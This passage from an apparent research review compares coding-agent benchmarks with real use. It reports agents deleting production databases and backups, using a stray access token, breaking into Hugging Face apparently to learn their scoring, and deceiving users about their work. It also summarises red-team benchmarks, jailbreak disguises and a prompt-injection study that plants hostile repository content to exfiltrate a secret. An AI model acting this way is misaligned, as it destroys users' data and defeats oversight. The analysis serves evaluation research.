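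Semgrep is a static analyser, so it examines code without running it. It can raise false alarms, for instance about a database query built from text that no outsider can influence. It also misses flaws that have no recognisable pattern, such as a missing permission check. If a web page shows any customer's invoice to anyone who changes the number in the address, every line of its code may still look normal. The scan therefore can't show whether agents forget such checks more or less often than people do.

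One rule produced 33% of all the new warnings. It flags automated build scripts that refer to someone else's code by a label, which the owner could later attach to malicious code. This is a real weakness, but it is a configuration problem, unlike, for example, a flaw in a login page. Baumann and colleagues do not break the rules down by coding mode, so part of the gap could come from agents writing more build scripts.

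The 3.8 figure also does not isolate the agent's effect, because developers chose how much to delegate. A beginner building a web application may leave everything to the agent, while an experienced developer maintaining a library may write the sensitive parts by hand. The web application would offer more openings for attack no matter who wrote it. To separate the agent's effect from the effects of the project and the developer, researchers would have to compare similar changes by the same developers in the same projects.

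Commit size may also matter. The warning rate for all commits together was 0.13, barely above the rate for developers alone, so vibe-coded commits can have contributed at most about 6% of the added lines, although 41% of sessions were vibe-coded. Commits in the other two modes must have been much larger on average. If some of them contained bulk additions, such as copied libraries or generated files, those lines would lower the warning rate regardless of how carefully developers write code.

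### Security flaws in real ChatGPT conversations

Most earlier studies of insecure AI-written code gave models scenarios that researchers had invented. Because such scenarios may not represent what programmers ask for, *WildCode Revisited* uses 82,843 real conversations from the public WildChat collection in which ChatGPT wrote code. The conversations date from April 2023 to May 2024, and about three quarters involved versions of GPT-3.5, so the results describe old chat models, not current agents.

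A scanner similar to Semgrep found very different rates for different weaknesses. Of 264 conversations with cryptographic code, 54 (about 20%) triggered at least one warning, mostly for outdated methods. About 15% of the C and C++ programs used functions that easily lead to memory errors. Database code was open to injection in 61 of 970 conversations, or about 6%. After a manual check, the team found only 17 cases of predictable random numbers used for security, among 3,032 conversations with random-number code. (The paper prints lower percentages for database code and random numbers, 3.93% and 0.47%, which do not match these counts.)

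Because these rates vary so much, the overall share of insecure code depends heavily on what users ask for. Some of the counts are also too low and others too high. The memory-error rules check for six risky functions and miss errors in how a program calculates memory addresses. The team judged 29% of the search patterns in the code vulnerable to inputs that make them run extremely slowly, but many of these are probably harmless because the attack works only if an outsider can supply the input.

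ChatGPT also invented software packages. Of 1,984 different Python packages that its code tried to load, 285 (14%) did not exist. An attacker could publish malicious code under such a name and wait for someone to install it. But each invented name appeared fewer than 50 times, and the names that appeared in hundreds of snippets were all real, so the share of snippets affected was probably much smaller than 14%.

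The team concludes that its results support the earlier studies, which used invented scenarios. The results confirm that insecure code also appears in answers to ordinary requests, but they don't show whether invented scenarios exaggerate the rate. To find that out, researchers would need to scan one model's answers to both kinds of prompt.

### What the makers have observed

Companies can monitor private sessions that outside researchers never see. Anthropic keeps an internal log of incidents in which its agents misbehaved. In one, an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches from a shared repository. In another, an agent uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and in a third, an agent tried to change the structure of a production database.

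Anthropic attributes all three actions to overeagerness, meaning that the model took initiative in ways the user had not intended. The company had already described this pattern in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, but that does not establish that a pre-release test covered any of them.

Asking the user for permission is a weak safeguard, because users of Claude Code approve 93% of requests. Anthropic now also offers an auto mode, in which a classifier decides whether an action can go ahead. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) compares auto mode with permission requests, using real sessions from May and June 2026. A model graded the harm in each session from 0, for a reversible change to local files, to 10, for irreversible harm to a whole company. Deleting rows from a production database would score 7.

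Anthropic concluded that auto mode leads to fewer harmful actions than manual approval. The programmer Simon Willison pointed out that auto mode would still have failed to prevent the harmful action in 11% of cases. Neither result shows how often harm occurs in ordinary use, because Anthropic examined only sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share their data.

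OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a general-purpose model built for long tasks revealed failures that pre-deployment evaluations had missed, and that the company paused access while it developed new tests and safeguards.

### Incidents in ordinary work

On 26 February 2026, Claude Code deleted the cloud infrastructure behind DataTalks.Club's course platform, according to reports collected by the AI Incident Database. The deletion took the platform offline and removed the database and its automatic backups, which put two and a half years of data at risk. Amazon's cloud service reportedly restored a copy later. It is unclear whether any pre-release test had covered the deletion of live infrastructure.

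Two months later, PocketOS, which makes booking and payment software for rental businesses, lost a live database and its backups. *Claude Wiped a Database in 9 Seconds After ‘Guessing Instead Of Verifying’* (Ticong, 2026) reports founder Jer Crane's account that a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the data. Anthropic had already documented overeager behaviour in this model, but it is unclear whether its tests had included a case where a stray token gave the agent access to a live database.

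The loss of production data that Replit acknowledged in 2025 was similar, and it is also unclear whether a pre-release test had covered that failure.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and caused real harm. They were taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation, not helping a developer. METR, an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation scored them. Developers seldom give an agent a hidden score to discover, so the break-in is weak evidence about ordinary use.

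### Unnoticed, uncounted and unreported failures

Developers object to some kinds of failure more often than others. As Tang and colleagues acknowledge, developers will probably complain when the agent ignores an instruction, but may just fix a small coding error themselves. If they complained about 80% of broken constraints but only 20% of coding errors, faulty code would be almost twice as common as broken constraints, even though the study recorded less than half as many cases of it. Security flaws can stay hidden even longer, and if an attacker exploits one months later, the original session will contain no record of it.

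Incident reports also don't give the total number of sessions in which the failure could have happened. In *Agentic Coding in the Wild*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues sampled 13 million GitHub Copilot sessions from June 2026 alone. If one session in a million ended in serious data loss, that sample would contain about 13 cases. Three known incidents over two years could reflect a rate far below one in a million or, if most losses go unreported, far above it.

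The study of 20,574 sessions found 11 episodes of hard-to-reverse damage, or about one in 1,900 sessions if each occurred in a different session. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere between about one in 1,000 and one in 3,700 by chance alone, even before allowing for labelling errors. The figure also covers only developers who publish their sessions. The Transluce study and the security scan also draw on SWE-chat, so neither provides an independent check on this group.

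A company that loses customers' data has good reason not to report it, and a developer who restores a backup in ten minutes may not think the failure worth reporting. Some published reports are also hard to verify. In August 2026, a developer wrote that Claude Opus 5 had wiped a production database with a command intended for a disposable test copy. The AI Incident Database lists the case, but the evidence is essentially the developer's own post and websites that repeated it.

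## Coding benchmarks compared with real requests

In usage logs, developers tend to write short requests and correct the agent as it works. Widely used coding benchmarks take their tasks from real projects, but they give the agent a long report and no further messages. Researchers have measured how much this difference affects coding performance by keeping a task fixed and changing only the request.

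### How SWE-bench turns an issue into a task

To build SWE-bench, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) started with about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept accepted pull requests that resolved an issue (a bug report or feature request) and changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests before and after each change and kept a task only if at least one test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

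For each task, the agent receives the text of the issue and a copy of the project from before the fix, but not the tests. It solves the task if its changes make the failing tests pass and don't break the tests that already passed.

The issues average 195 words, probably because people write them for strangers. Someone who reports a bug to a project's maintainers has to explain what happened on a computer the maintainers can't see. GitHub's standard issue forms also have sections for steps to reproduce the bug, the expected behaviour and the software versions.

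Later versions of SWE-bench left out many of the vaguer issues. For SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 tasks, the SWE-bench team removed every issue with fewer than 40 words. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 developers checked 1,699 tasks. Three developers rated each task, and OpenAI discarded it if any of them found a serious problem. The developers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might reject a correct solution. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 tasks that passed this check.

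Benchmarks that grade solutions with fixed, hidden tests need complete prompts. In one of OpenAI's examples, an issue describes a function that ignores one of its settings. A solution passes the tests only if it displays a particular warning, in the exact words that the project's developers agreed on after the issue was posted. An agent that sees only the issue has almost no chance of passing. Real requests can be vaguer because the developer can look at the result and accept any of several solutions.

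### What developers leave out

In *RealSWE*, Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026) compared 718 requests from the first release of SWE-chat with 1,229 problem statements from two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor with larger projects and several programming languages. To select the SWE-chat requests, they took the first request in each session, kept those that asked for new code or debugging, and removed text that the user had not written.

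GPT-5.4 classified the information in each prompt by type. Almost every prompt described the problem, meaning the bug to fix or the feature to add. The table gives the share of prompts that contained each of the other types.

| Information besides the problem | Real requests | Benchmark problems |
|---|---|---|
| Bug fixes: desired behaviour | 5.4% | 73.5% |
| Bug fixes: steps to reproduce the bug | 8.9% | 66.9% |
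| Bug fixes: software environment | 3.3% | 25.9% |
| Bug fixes: other details | 26.9% | 47.8% |
| Feature requests: motivation | 8.9% | 96.1% |
| Feature requests: other details | 29.6% | 53.4% |

Of the real requests, 88% contain only a problem statement, sometimes with details such as a link or a date, compared with 7% of the benchmark problems. Kim and colleagues classify 87% of the real requests as casual and 94% of the benchmark problems as formal. About half of the real requests contain commands, while about 89% of the benchmark problems mainly describe a situation.

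The difference in average length is smaller. The real requests average 1,427 characters, while the averages for four SWE-bench-style benchmarks range from 1,672 to 2,776. Kim and colleagues count error messages as part of the problem statement, so a "bare" request can include a long pasted error.

The 88% figure covers only requests that developers typed, but agents also receive requests written by models. The team removed 542 of the 1,589 first requests for new code or debugging because a model had written them. Nearly all were plans from Claude Code's plan mode, in which the agent drafts a plan before it changes any code. Such plans are probably detailed. If all 542 removed requests were detailed, sparse requests would make up about half of the combined set.

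### The same task with a shorter request

Kim and colleagues then tested whether the missing information matters. They built 381 task families from the benchmark problems, 192 for bug fixes and 189 for feature requests. All versions of a task in a family share the same project, tests and reference solution, and only the request varies. GPT-5.4 first sorted the lines of the original problem by kind of information, so that the team could include or omit each kind. It then rewrote the text as casual commands, leaving code, error messages and file names unchanged.

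A SWE-bench Verified task printed in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) shows what such shortening removes. It concerns pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of Python code. The original issue contains:

- the problem, which is that pyreverse ignores type hints (notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds)
- a short piece of code that reproduces it, and a picture of the current diagram
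- the desired output, "a : String"
- the versions of Python and two other programs.

Written like a SWE-chat request, the same task might be "make pyreverse use python type hints". The agent would have to guess how the diagram should display the type, and might choose "a : str". Short feature requests can also leave out why the feature is wanted. For example, one of the short versions in RealSWE is just "Add a `skip-checks` option to the `runserver` command".

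For the main experiment, the team chose one short version from each family, matching the proportions of bare and nearly bare requests in SWE-chat. Seven models attempted the original and short versions three times each in Mini-SWE-agent, the minimal scaffold that Feng and colleagues also used.

| Model | Solved with original request | Solved with short request | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
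| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53.9% | 45.9% | −8.0 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 50.1% | 43.5% | −6.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 49.7% | 41.6% | −8.0 |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 49.1% | 44.0% | −5.1 |
| MiMo V2.5 | 48.4% | 40.7% | −7.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.1% | 36.7% | −5.4 |
| MiniMax M3 | 34.1% | 30.1% | −4.0 |

Every model solved fewer tasks with the short requests, by 6.4 percentage points on average. Success fell by 9.1 points on bug fixes and 3.7 on feature requests. Kim and colleagues calculated these changes before rounding.

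The ranking also changed. With the original requests, MiMo V2.5 Pro came fourth, one point behind Qwen3.7 Plus. With the short requests, it came second, half a point ahead of Qwen. A company that relied on the original scores might have chosen Qwen, which cost about 2.5 times as much per task. But these gaps are no larger than the variation between runs of MiMo V2.5 Pro. Kim and colleagues found the shift between the two models statistically significant (p = 0.040). However, seven models form 21 pairs, so if they picked this pair after seeing the scores, it would not be surprising to get one such result by chance.

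For four of the models, the team also tested kinds of information separately by adding and removing them. Stating the desired behaviour in a bare bug report raised success by 8.0 points on average, with a clear gain for all four. Steps to reproduce the bug, the software environment and other details together added only 1.8 points. For feature requests, stating the motivation added 3.4 points on average, but the gain was statistically clear for only one model.

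Style had little effect. When the casual version kept all the original information, average success did not change on bug fixes and fell by 1.8 points on feature requests. None of the eight comparisons was statistically significant, but each used fewer than 200 tasks, so the experiment could have missed a difference of a few points.

Reweighting a test to match real use assumes conditional invariance, and these results also show how that assumption can fail. In RealSWE, success on the same bugs differed by about 9 points depending on the request. An evaluator who reweighted SWE-bench scores would at least have to treat bug reports that state the desired behaviour and those that don't as separate kinds.

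### Rewritten requests and authentic ones

*Saving SWE-Bench*, by Spandan Garg, Benjamin Steenhoek and Yufan Huang, also rewrites benchmark tasks to resemble what developers type, using patterns from real interactions. Kim and colleagues point out that it changes several properties of a request at once. If a rewritten bug report is more casual and also omits the desired behaviour, either change could explain a lower score. The results can therefore measure the combined effect of a more lifelike request, but they are not enough to advise developers on what to include.

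Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes CursorBench, a private benchmark that takes tasks from the company's engineers' sessions with agents and does not rewrite them. The median request is 390 characters long, compared with 1,185 to 3,055 in the public benchmarks Cursor examined. The median solution changes 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Multilingual, a version that covers more programming languages.

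In one CursorBench task, an engineer complains that a program reports failure even though its second and third attempts succeeded. The engineer points to part of a file and some logs and asks the agent for a fix. The logs contain unrelated warnings, and the cause is a bug in a tool that converts the code before it runs. Another task, according to Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, consists of a pasted error trace and the word "fix".

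Some models rank differently on CursorBench than on public benchmarks. In Cursor's tests, Claude Opus 4.5 beat GPT-5.2 on SWE-bench Multilingual by 73.8% to 68.3%, but lost to it on CursorBench by 48.4% to 56.5%. Cursor argues that public scores often correlate only loosely with how useful a model is in practice. But in its own results the two benchmarks rank models fairly similarly, with a rank correlation of about 0.87 across the ten models it lists.

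The reversal between Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 cannot be attributed to short requests, because the tasks, projects, amount of work and scoring also differ. CursorBench is close to Brunswik's representative design, while RealSWE is closer to the systematic design he criticised. RealSWE isolates the effect of one feature, but its requests are artificial and its tasks still come from SWE-bench. CursorBench is the better choice for finding out which model will serve Cursor's engineers best, but explaining why a model does worse on real requests requires something like RealSWE.

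Authentic sessions also contain private code, so outsiders cannot inspect CursorBench or repeat its results. Cursor has a commercial interest in the results because it sells its own model, Composer, which it trained in a close copy of its product. But a company with a steady supply of sessions can update its benchmark as use changes, and Cursor has since added tasks such as planning, code review and managing long-running jobs. In version 4.1, the best model, Google's Gemini 4 Neon, scores 65.4%. Scores from different versions are not comparable, so they cannot be used to measure how fast models are improving.

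Choosing tasks from real use can introduce its own bias. Yu, Chen and colleagues built *RealisticCodeBench*, a set of 376 small programming problems, from GitHub code that developers had labelled as written by ChatGPT or Copilot. Developers mostly publish such code when it works well enough to keep. The benchmark therefore leaves out requests on which the assistant failed badly, so its scores could overstate how often a model succeeds in real use.

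### Would real developers lose as much?

The 6.4-point fall is in how often an agent passes a fixed set of tests on its only attempt. In a real session, the developer can supply a missing detail after seeing the first result, and SWE-chat users often pushed back. Agents may therefore finish more of these tasks than RealSWE suggests, but with more of the developer's time. In real use, agents may also find the missing information elsewhere, such as in an attached log or the project's standing instructions.

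Some attempts that fail the tests might have satisfied the person who asked. For example, a developer who wanted type hints in a diagram might be happy with "a : str". The desired behaviour often includes the details that the tests check, especially in SWE-Bench Pro, which supplies a list of requirements with each task. Kim and colleagues merged this list into the request before sorting it, and much of it probably ended up as desired behaviour. Part of the 8-point gain could therefore come from knowing what the tests require rather than from understanding the developer better.

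Flaws in the tests add to this uncertainty. The tests for the pyreverse task require a function called `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the issue, so many valid solutions fail whichever request the agent receives. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken, some because the prompt omits requirements that the tests enforce. At least 45% of RealSWE's tasks come from SWE-Bench Pro.

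A model also did the rewriting. The team had two people compare 100 pairs of requests without knowing which request in each pair was rewritten. They judged the rewritten one more casual in 82% of their decisions and more like a command in 97%. These results support the style of the requests, but not the choice of what to leave out. RealSWE drops entire lines, whereas a developer who writes only one sentence can still include the desired behaviour, for instance "this should return 0, not crash". Li and colleagues found that simulated developers behave quite differently from real ones, which is a reason for caution here.

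The fall would probably be somewhat smaller across SWE-bench as a whole, because the team used only problems that contained every kind of information it wanted to add or remove, apart from some bug reports to which it added the software environment. Most SWE-bench problems contain less of this information. About a quarter of the bug reports, for example, don't state the desired behaviour, so shortening them would probably cause a smaller fall.

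Memorisation could have the opposite effect. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce parts of some SWE-bench Verified issues or solutions from memory. An agent that remembers the solution needs less information from the request, so the fall could be larger on a company's private code. Kim and colleagues tested neither these three models nor the strongest models of the time, such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. Stronger models might guess a developer's intentions better, but the higher-scoring models in RealSWE did not lose a clearly smaller share of their successes.

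The 718 requests come from early adopters who agreed to publish their sessions, and beginners or company developers may write differently. Cursor's engineers also write short requests, which provides some independent support, though they too use agents constantly. For these groups, there is good evidence that real requests contain much less information than benchmark problems, but the size of the resulting loss is much less certain.

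### From coding skill to safety

RealSWE measures capability. Its score does not record whether an agent deleted a file it should have kept, introduced a security flaw or weakened a test. A 6.4-point drop in success therefore does not mean that safety failures become more common.

The result applies to harmful actions only if missing information affects them in the same way as it affects success. This is plausible for actions that exceed what the developer wanted. If a developer types only "clean up the test data", the agent has to guess which data it may delete. But a cautious agent might respond to a vague request by asking a question or investigating first, and so do less harm than it would with a detailed request that contains a mistake.

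Researchers could test this with the same method, keeping a project and its dangers fixed, varying what the request contains, and counting both harmful actions and completed tasks. They would also have to prevent the agent from recognising that it is being tested. SWE-bench tasks are a poor starting point for this, since GPT-5.2's reasoning on one of them includes a reference to hidden tests that will check the new behaviour.

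The small effect of style is even weaker evidence about safety, because the agents in RealSWE had no reason to refuse any request. Angell and colleagues found that wording can matter much more when a chat request is harmful. RealSWE also copied the style of ordinary developers, and people who want malware may write differently. A realistic test of refusals would need a sample of requests from such people, which SWE-chat was not designed to provide.

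## Red-team prompts compared with real requests

SWE-bench tasks at least come from problems that somebody reported. Red-teamers usually start from a kind of harm, then write or generate requests that might lead an assistant to cause it. Their prompts can differ from real requests in wording, as benchmark prompts do, and also in what the user wants.

### Where the prompts come from

RedCode, published in 2024, was an early safety benchmark for agents that run code. *RedCodeAgent* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2025) describes the benchmark's two parts. RedCode-Exec has 810 requests for risky operations, such as deleting a sensitive system file, with 30 requests in each of 27 scenarios. Fourteen scenarios came from earlier agent safety benchmarks and 13 from the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of software flaws. RedCode-Gen has 160 descriptions of Python functions based on eight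 families of malware, including ransomware and spyware. RMCBench, also from 2024, includes 182 written requests for malicious code.

A catalogue of flaws lists what can go wrong in software, and earlier benchmarks reflect what researchers worried about, but neither records what developers ask coding assistants to do.

In *PurpCode*, Liu, Diwan and colleagues (2025) started from vulnerable code instead. They gathered about 92,000 samples from a database of open-source vulnerabilities, earlier datasets and a model they told to break particular security rules, and kept the 7,288 that a code scanner confirmed as flawed. DeepSeek-R1, a language model, then wrote requests likely to produce similar code. A prompt could therefore be based on a real flaw even though no developer had made the request.

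Some of these prompts only describe what the code should do, as an ordinary request might, while others explicitly ask for the flaw. One sample prompt requests a program that sends email and adds, "Ensure security measures are not considered." The ChatGPT users in *WildCode Revisited* seldom mentioned security, so such a request is probably far from typical. But the PurpCode team wanted material for training a safer model, and for that, covering a wide range of flaws matters more than matching how common each one is.

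*Code as a Weapon* (2026) pools four earlier prompt collections and contains 1,554 prompts that a panel of judges agreed were requests for malicious code. The labels hardly changed when an almost entirely different panel judged the prompts. This is good evidence that the labels are reliable, but not that anyone sends such prompts. Pooling also can't add a kind of request that all four collections lack. The paper names one set it left out, Innoc2Scam-bench, whose 1,377 prompts look like innocent developer requests and never state a malicious purpose.

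By 2026, researchers were building sets that place the agent in a whole project. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) has a coding part with 330 benign tasks and more than 120 malicious ones, and its nine risk categories follow established security standards. Feng and colleagues came closer to real use with *V3AST-Bench*, taking its risk categories from GitHub issues about safety problems in Codex and Claude Code, and from the policy that Claude Code's auto mode uses to judge actions.

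| Set | Where the risks came from | Main failures it targets |
|---|---|---|
| RedCode (2024) | Earlier benchmarks, a catalogue of flaws, malware families | Risky operations, malware |
| PurpCode (2025) | Code with confirmed flaws | Insecure code, help with attacks |
| ASTRA (2025) | The researchers' own experience | Insecure code, help with attacks |
| DTap, coding part (2026) | Security standards | Harmful operations, malicious requests |
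| V3AST-Bench (2026) | Users' issue reports, Claude Code's safety policy | Destructive operations, untrusted code, insecure code |

None of the sources in the middle column is a usage log. Issue reports come closest, because they describe failures that deployed agents produced. Like incident reports, they can help an evaluator decide what to test but don't show how common each failure is.

### Harm that the user asks for

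In RedCode, the user asks for a harmful action, and the agent scores well by refusing. In everyday sessions, the problem is more often that the agent does something the user did not want, such as ignoring a restriction. Refusing the request would not help, because the request is legitimate. An agent that refuses every RedCode prompt could therefore still delete a customer's records while tidying up a project.

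*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list kept by METR, contains 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against the user's intention. In 25 of them, the agent went beyond its task and deceived someone about it. Malicious requests are unlikely to reveal this kind of failure, because the user in each prompt wants the harmful result.

*SABER* (2026) similarly criticizes earlier benchmarks for testing whether agents comply with openly harmful requests, but not whether they choose unsafe operations on their own during legitimate work, such as running a destructive command without asking. It also argues against judging safety from the instruction alone. Resetting a database is routine during development but catastrophic in production, so a test has to include the clues an agent would need to tell which database it is working on.

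Some RedCode scenarios require the agent to read a sensitive file or list the contents of a sensitive folder, which a system administrator might have good reason to do. If the prompt does not explain who is asking and why, it is hard to say whether an agent that complies has failed.

Even the sets that target unwanted actions leave out much of what developers complain about. Broken constraints and inaccurate reports of the agent's work were both common in the sessions that Tang and colleagues studied, but neither is a category in RedCode, RMCBench or PurpCode. Omitting such failures makes some sense in a safety benchmark, since most of them only waste the developer's time or reduce their trust. But broken constraints also include serious failures, such as ignoring "don't touch the live database", and a set without innocent users and explicit restrictions would miss them.

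### Measuring the distance from real prompts

Kaur numerically compared red-team prompts with 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million conversations with chat models. The red-team prompts came from AdvBench and HarmBench, two widely used sets of harmful requests.

Kaur converted each prompt to a list of numbers in two ways. The first, TF-IDF, is based on the words in the prompt and gives more weight to words that are rare in the whole collection. The second uses embeddings, which are numerical representations of meaning produced by a language model. "Fix this bug" and "repair the error" share no words, but their embeddings would be close. The usual measure of similarity between two such lists, a and b, is

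similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and 0 when they have nothing in common.

| Prompts compared | Word overlap | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark prompts with each other | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Benchmark prompts with real queries | 0.057 | 0.055 |

By either method, the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to real queries. Kaur concludes that the benchmarks do not represent ordinary traffic.

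That conclusion is almost certainly right, since few people ask a chatbot for help with a crime, but the figures are weaker evidence for it than they look. People ask chatbots about so many things that two random real queries may also have little in common. Kaur gives no figure for the similarity of real queries to each other. If it were also about 0.055, benchmark prompts would be as similar to real queries, on average, as real queries are to each other. A collection of 500 requests to sort a list in Python would also closely resemble each other and be unlike most chat, even though each request would be ordinary.

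Kaur's other distance measures raise the same doubt. The two benchmarks were 0.014 to 0.022 from each other and 0.014 to 0.020 from the real queries. They were about as far from each other as from real use, which is hard to reconcile with Kaur's description of them as samples from a narrow and partly redundant region.

The comparison also doesn't show how closely red-team prompts resemble real attacks, because LMSYS-Chat-1M mostly represents ordinary use. Kaur points out that a red-team set could be far from ordinary use but close to what real attackers send, as its designers intend. Researchers would need a large collection of real attacks to test this. Kaur knows of no public one and considers building it more urgent than enlarging the existing benchmarks.

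The comparison also doesn't cover coding. The real queries are general chat, and AdvBench and HarmBench are general sets of harmful requests. RealSWE compared real coding requests with benchmark prompts, but those benchmarks measure skill. Researchers could apply Kaur's method to the prompts in RedCode and SWE-chat. They would have to decide how to handle short follow-ups such as "Yes, the second one", and to measure how similar SWE-chat's prompts are to each other as a baseline.

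Even a good measure of distance would not show how much failure rates differ, because two prompts with nearly the same meaning can produce very different results. Angell and colleagues found this with reworded chat requests.

### Plausible requests and strange ones

Xu and colleagues designed ASTRA because they thought red-teaming lacked realism. They call an input realistic if it could plausibly come up in the work a system is meant for. In their view, a model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs is largely incidental and reveals little about how it will behave in real settings.

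Xu and colleagues support this with their own tests of 17 published attacks, most of which surround the harmful request with an unrealistic context. Recent defences, including their own, easily stopped the attacks. They acknowledge that an attacker could deliberately use a strange request, but expect models to become better at rejecting anything outside their job. Defences that stop known attacks may still fail against new ones, so this result does not justify leaving strange prompts out of a worst-case test.

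Experiments by Guo and colleagues give each side some support. They applied five existing methods of disguising harmful requests to RedCode's 810 risky operations. Against OpenCodeInterpreter, a research agent, the plain requests succeeded 55.5% of the time. None of the five methods raised that rate, and one lowered it to 29.3%. Guo and colleagues think this is because an attack succeeds only if the agent also produces working code, which these methods do nothing to ensure. On RedCode's malware prompts, however, the best method raised the success rate from 9.4% to 35.6%. OpenCodeInterpreter refused 90% of the plain malware prompts, which left much more room for a disguise to help.

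ASTRA's own prompts vary along six dimensions for secure code and eight for security advice, which Xu and colleagues chose from experience. ASTRA then searched for boundary cases, where the systems judging safety disagreed. In one case, a code scanner flagged a program for failing to check its input, while some models classified it as safe, apparently because a variable name contained the word "trusted".

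This is an efficient way to find weaknesses. ASTRA found 11% to 66% more problems than existing techniques, and its test cases made safety training 17% more effective. Xu and colleagues believe that developers are more likely to run into the problems ASTRA finds than those exposed by fictional scenarios. That is plausible, but confirming it would require a comparison with usage logs. Boundary cases are also unusual by design, even among realistic requests.

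### Ordinary requests in a poisoned project

*Beyond the Payload* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) kept the attacker's goal fixed and varied the developer's request, whereas most research on prompt injection varies what the attacker does.

They took 20 popular open-source projects, five in each of four programming languages, and planted hostile content in the project files. If the attack worked, the agent sent a dummy secret to a server that the researchers controlled. The team varied three things on the developer's side:

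- the task, which was to install the project, run its tests, fix a bug or add a feature
- the wording, which was either plain or in one of three styles based on real prompts
- the configuration, which had no standing instructions, ordinary ones collected from GitHub, or ordinary ones plus security rules.

The team tried each of the resulting 48 combinations in all 20 projects with two versions of the hostile content, for 1,920 trials in total. The agent was Codex running GPT-5.4, and GPT-4o judged whether the agent had warned the user.

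| Task | Attack success rate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Run the tests | 45.5% | 41.1% to 50.0% |
| Install the project | 24.9% | 21.2% to 28.9% |
| Add a feature | 14.8% | 11.9% to 18.2% |
| Fix a bug | 8.6% | 6.4% to 11.5% |

The attack succeeded about 5.3 times as often when the developer asked for a test run as when they asked for a bug fix. The paper gives the ratio as 4.5, which does not match its own rates. The margins of error are probably somewhat too narrow, because they treat trials in the same project as independent, but that cannot explain such a large difference.

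Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference between tasks to how the agent treats files. An agent fixing a bug reads and edits selected parts of the code, so it is less likely to run the hostile file. An agent told to run the tests treats test files as files to execute. Even after reading the hostile file, the agent warned the user only 11.3% of the time when running tests, compared with 35.7% during installation. The type of file could explain part of that gap, because the hostile content was in a configuration file for the installation task and in a test file for the other three tasks.

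The attack succeeded 8.6% of the time when the agent was asked to fix bugs and 45.5% of the time when it was asked to run tests, with the same attacker's goal, so an evaluator who tested only one task could have reported either rate. The average over the four tasks is 23.5% if developers request each equally often. It would be 16.4% if bug fixes and features each made up 40% of requests and the other 20% were divided between installing and testing. These rates apply only to projects that already contain hostile content, and the study does not estimate how common such projects are.

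### How the developer words the request

Wording mattered less than the task. To find realistic prompt styles, Zhu and colleagues collected screenshots of coding-agent use from the social networks X and Xiaohongshu. They extracted 1,296 prompts and kept 635. Of the 661 they discarded, 584 had fewer than five words. A language model scored the remaining prompts on 12 features, such as directness and vagueness, and the team sorted the prompts into 15 styles.

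The team then tried all 15 styles in a small experiment and chose the three whose attack success rates differed most from that of the plain wording. This is a good way to find out whether wording can matter, but a poor way to represent how developers write. The terse, vague style did turn out to be the most common of the 15, with 151 prompts. The other two, a chatty style and one full of typing errors, had only 37 and 19. (The group sizes in the paper add up to 868 instead of 635, so they are only a rough guide.)

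Choosing the most extreme results of a small experiment also tends to exaggerate effects, because some of the extremes are due to chance. In the first experiment, the terse style lowered attack success by 10.6 percentage points, the chatty style lowered it by 5.2, and typing errors raised it by 7.3. In the paper's later analysis, the differences were 4.8, 3.6 and 2.0 points. Only the terse style's effect was statistically significant, and only just (p = 0.036).

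The paper gives two incompatible explanations for why terse requests are safer. In one passage, the agent explores the project more thoroughly and discovers the hostile content. In another, the agent does less work and never triggers it. The evidence favours the second. In one pair of trials, the agent made 52 tool calls and ran tests six times after the plain request, but made 37 calls and ran tests twice after the terse one. It also warned users slightly less often after terse requests overall, so it does not seem to have become more cautious. Developers who write terse requests may therefore be safer but get code that the agent has tested less.

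These prompts are less realistic than their origin suggests. People probably post unusual or amusing exchanges more often than routine ones. The team also removed prompts of fewer than five words, which excluded the brief corrections common in real sessions. A language model then rewrote the study's tasks in each style, but every version of a bug fix or feature request still included the full text of the GitHub issue. The experiment therefore tested vague phrasing with complete information, whereas the real requests in RealSWE often lacked that information.

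Adding security rules to the configuration made the agent warn users more often but did not reliably reduce successful attacks, often because the warning came after the damage. The team also ran smaller comparisons with GPT-5.5 in Codex, GPT-5.4 in OpenCode (another scaffold), and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code. Running tests was the riskiest task in all of them, and Claude Code resisted the attacks best. Every agent could act without asking permission. Approval requests might have stopped some attacks, but Claude Code users rarely reject them.

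### Commercial assistants and research agents

Most red-team studies test models or research agents, so their results may not apply to the products developers use. Guo and colleagues gave RedCode's 810 plain requests for risky operations to three research agents and two commercial assistants, Cursor and Codeium.

| Agent | Harmful result | Refused | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | 62.6% | 7.0% | 30.4% |
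| Codeium | 61.0% | 5.9% | 33.1% |
| ReAct | 56.7% | 11.4% | 32.0% |
| OpenCodeInterpreter | 55.5% | 14.7% | 29.8% |
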